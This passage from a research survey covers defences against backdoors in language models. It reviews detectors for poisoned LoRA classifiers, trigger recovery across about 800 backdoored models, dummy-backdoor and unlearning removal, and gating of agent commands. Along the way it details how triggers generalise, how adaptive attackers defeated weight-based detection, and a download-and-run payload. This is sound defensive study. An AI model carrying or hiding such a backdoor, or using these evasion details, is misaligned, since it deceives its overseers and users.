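In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle also tested two detectors on the backdoored prompt-injection classifiers. One, a behavioural detector, puts 21 prefixes in front of known injections and measures how often each prefix flips the classifier's label to "harmless". It calculates the average flip rate and the gap between the highest rate and the average. For one adapter trained with 20 poisoned examples, the most effective prefix flipped 53% of the injections and the average was 9%, a gap of 44 points. The gap for a clean adapter was about two points.

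On 30 poisoned and 4 clean adapters, both statistics separated the groups perfectly, even without the exact trigger among the prefixes. But the remaining prefixes still included RFC citations, and the backdoor had generalised to them. When Lelle removed every RFC citation, the detector caught 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the statistic, with no false alarms. It missed only weak backdoors trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples. For the trigger made of common words, the gap statistic failed completely when the trigger wasn't among the prefixes, because no other prefix set off the backdoor.

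Lelle's other detector measures the size of the adapter's changes to each of 196 weight matrices, without running the model, and calculates how much those sizes vary. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model the AUC was 1.00, but the highest clean value and the lowest poisoned one differed by only about 1%. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the AUC fell to 0.65, because random differences between training runs affected the weights more than the poison did. Even on the smaller model, a threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 one. The behavioural detector's threshold did transfer to the larger model. Both detectors need more than four clean adapters to give trustworthy false-positive rates.

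A comparison with clean models can even reveal part of the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token. The raw measurements are nearly useless, because any two clean fine-tunes of the same model produce similar rankings. The method therefore compares each token's value s with the values from about five clean fine-tunes:

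standard score = (s − clean average) / clean standard deviation

The method ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-scoring token was "ledger". But attackers who designed their training to defeat the method reduced its success to zero, in some cases without weakening the backdoor. The method also requires the original base model, and the paper quotes TrojAI's conclusion that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

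### Recovering triggers from 800 models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test, with roughly 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows which payload to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

Gradient-guided searches found general jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger. Participants in the earlier competitions had likewise found strings that worked but weren't planted. Trying candidates directly worked better. Hughes and colleagues added about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well.

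However, they had included the planted trigger in the list of candidates, and they inserted each candidate at the position used in training. A real defender could try every token in the vocabulary, which would take about 19 million runs with 128,000 tokens and 150 prompts. Trying every pair of tokens would take about 2.5 trillion. Exhaustive search therefore favours defenders when the trigger is one token, including an under-trained one, but not when it is a phrase. Some of the benchmark's backdoors respond to a subject or a writing style, so they have no fixed string to search for.

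In a post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that many unplanted tokens also unlocked harmful answers in the poisoned models. In one model, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. They then measured how each token affected the model's reliance on the weights involved in refusing. Combined with a measure of refusal, this recovered 42% of the triggers, while gradient-guided search recovered none. A model that so many tokens can jailbreak is suspicious even if nobody finds the trigger.

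They also argue that a defender has to know the payload, because every language model contains harmless behaviour that resembles a backdoor. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model answer in Spanish, which nobody considers an attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner doesn't need this knowledge, and BAIT makes the same claim. Each position makes sense for a different kind of payload. An identical answer to every question is suspicious whatever its content, but a scanner can't recognise a change in tone or a biased recommendation as malicious unless the defender specifies what to look for.

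### Training away a decoy

Ordinary clean training weakens backdoors unpredictably, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't directly train the model to ignore it. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tried an indirect method in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They took a model with an unknown backdoor that unlocked harmful answers and planted a second backdoor in it with the trigger "BadMagic". They then trained the model on 200 examples that paired "BadMagic" with refusals.

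The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with three kinds of unknown trigger. The last column gives the quality of normal answers, from 0 to 10, for the model with the random-string trigger.

| Defence | Random string | Writing style | Sentence structure | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.30 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.40 |
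| BEEAR, an earlier removal method | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.59 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.44 |

The dummy backdoor worked about as well on Qwen and Mistral models, though it lowered the quality of Mistral's answers by about half a point. Each success rate comes from 99 requests, so a rate of 1.0% means one answer.

Iwahana and colleagues think the method works because different triggers for the same payload use partly the same internal mechanism. They found that, in the middle and later layers, the activation changes caused by different kinds of trigger had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. The method may also work on the random string for a simpler reason. "BadMagic" already unlocked 33.3% of harmful answers before anyone had planted it, compared with 5.1% without a trigger, so the unknown backdoor partly responded to odd strings in general. This can't explain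 the results for writing style and sentence structure, where "BadMagic" had little effect before it was planted.

This method requires the defender to know what kind of payload to expect, because a dummy backdoor that produced insults didn't reliably remove one that unlocked harmful answers. Kim and Lee's results suggest that an exact match isn't always necessary. They planted four triggers, including "mn" and "bb", that produced strings of random words, and then trained the model on 128 clean examples to give normal answers to those triggers. This reduced the success rate of an unknown backdoor that produced rude answers to 0.9% or less with all four kinds of trigger they tested, on both Llama 2 7B and Qwen3-8B. It also lowered Qwen3-8B's clean accuracy by 1.4 to 5.5 percentage points. The two studies used different training methods and amounts of poison, so it isn't clear why a mismatched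 payload worked in one and not in the other.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied what happens to other backdoors when a defender removes a known one. They used six models, each with eight backdoors, such as switching to French, writing in capitals or repeating a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into about 200 otherwise unchanged ordinary texts and trained the model on these and about 20,000 clean ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed letter case also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not suppress it, so the effect wasn't ordinary forgetting.

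In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other, even though both came from pretraining. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence usually survived the removal of the others. Bouger and colleagues found that a backdoor weakened most when removing a different one changed the model's activations in nearly the same way as removing it directly would have. Across five models, the rank correlation between the distance separating these two activation changes and the backdoor's remaining success rate was between 0.72 and 0.95.

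All the triggers in that study consisted of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore such strings. That would still help against the triggers an attacker is most likely to choose, but not against triggers written in ordinary language. Iwahana and colleagues also didn't test the defence against an attacker who knows about it and builds a backdoor that works differently inside the model. Defenders who don't know the real trigger can't confirm that the removal worked, because they can test only the dummy trigger.

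### Checking an agent's actions

When a backdoored model works as an agent, its payload does no harm until a program carries it out, so a defender can still block it at that stage. Hu and colleagues discuss checks on the agent's actions as a potential defence, alongside better control of the training data. Their payload was a command that downloads and runs a script. A program outside the model could hold any such command until the user approves it, or allow downloads only from listed addresses. It could also run the agent in an isolated environment without access to passwords or the network.

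These checks don't depend on the trigger's form, so they work equally well against a rare string, a file path or a topic. They also stop the same command when it results from prompt injection or a mistake.

A harmful action can look like a normal one. If a user has asked for a setup script, the attacker's command may differ from a legitimate one only in its address, and a user who approves dozens of commands a day may not notice. A second language model that reviews the commands may have learned the same backdoor from the same web text, so fixed rules or a reviewer with different training data would be safer. Checks on commands also miss payloads that consist only of text, such as a false medical label or a biased answer. Insecure code can pass them too, because the agent only writes a file, and the damage comes when somebody runs the program.
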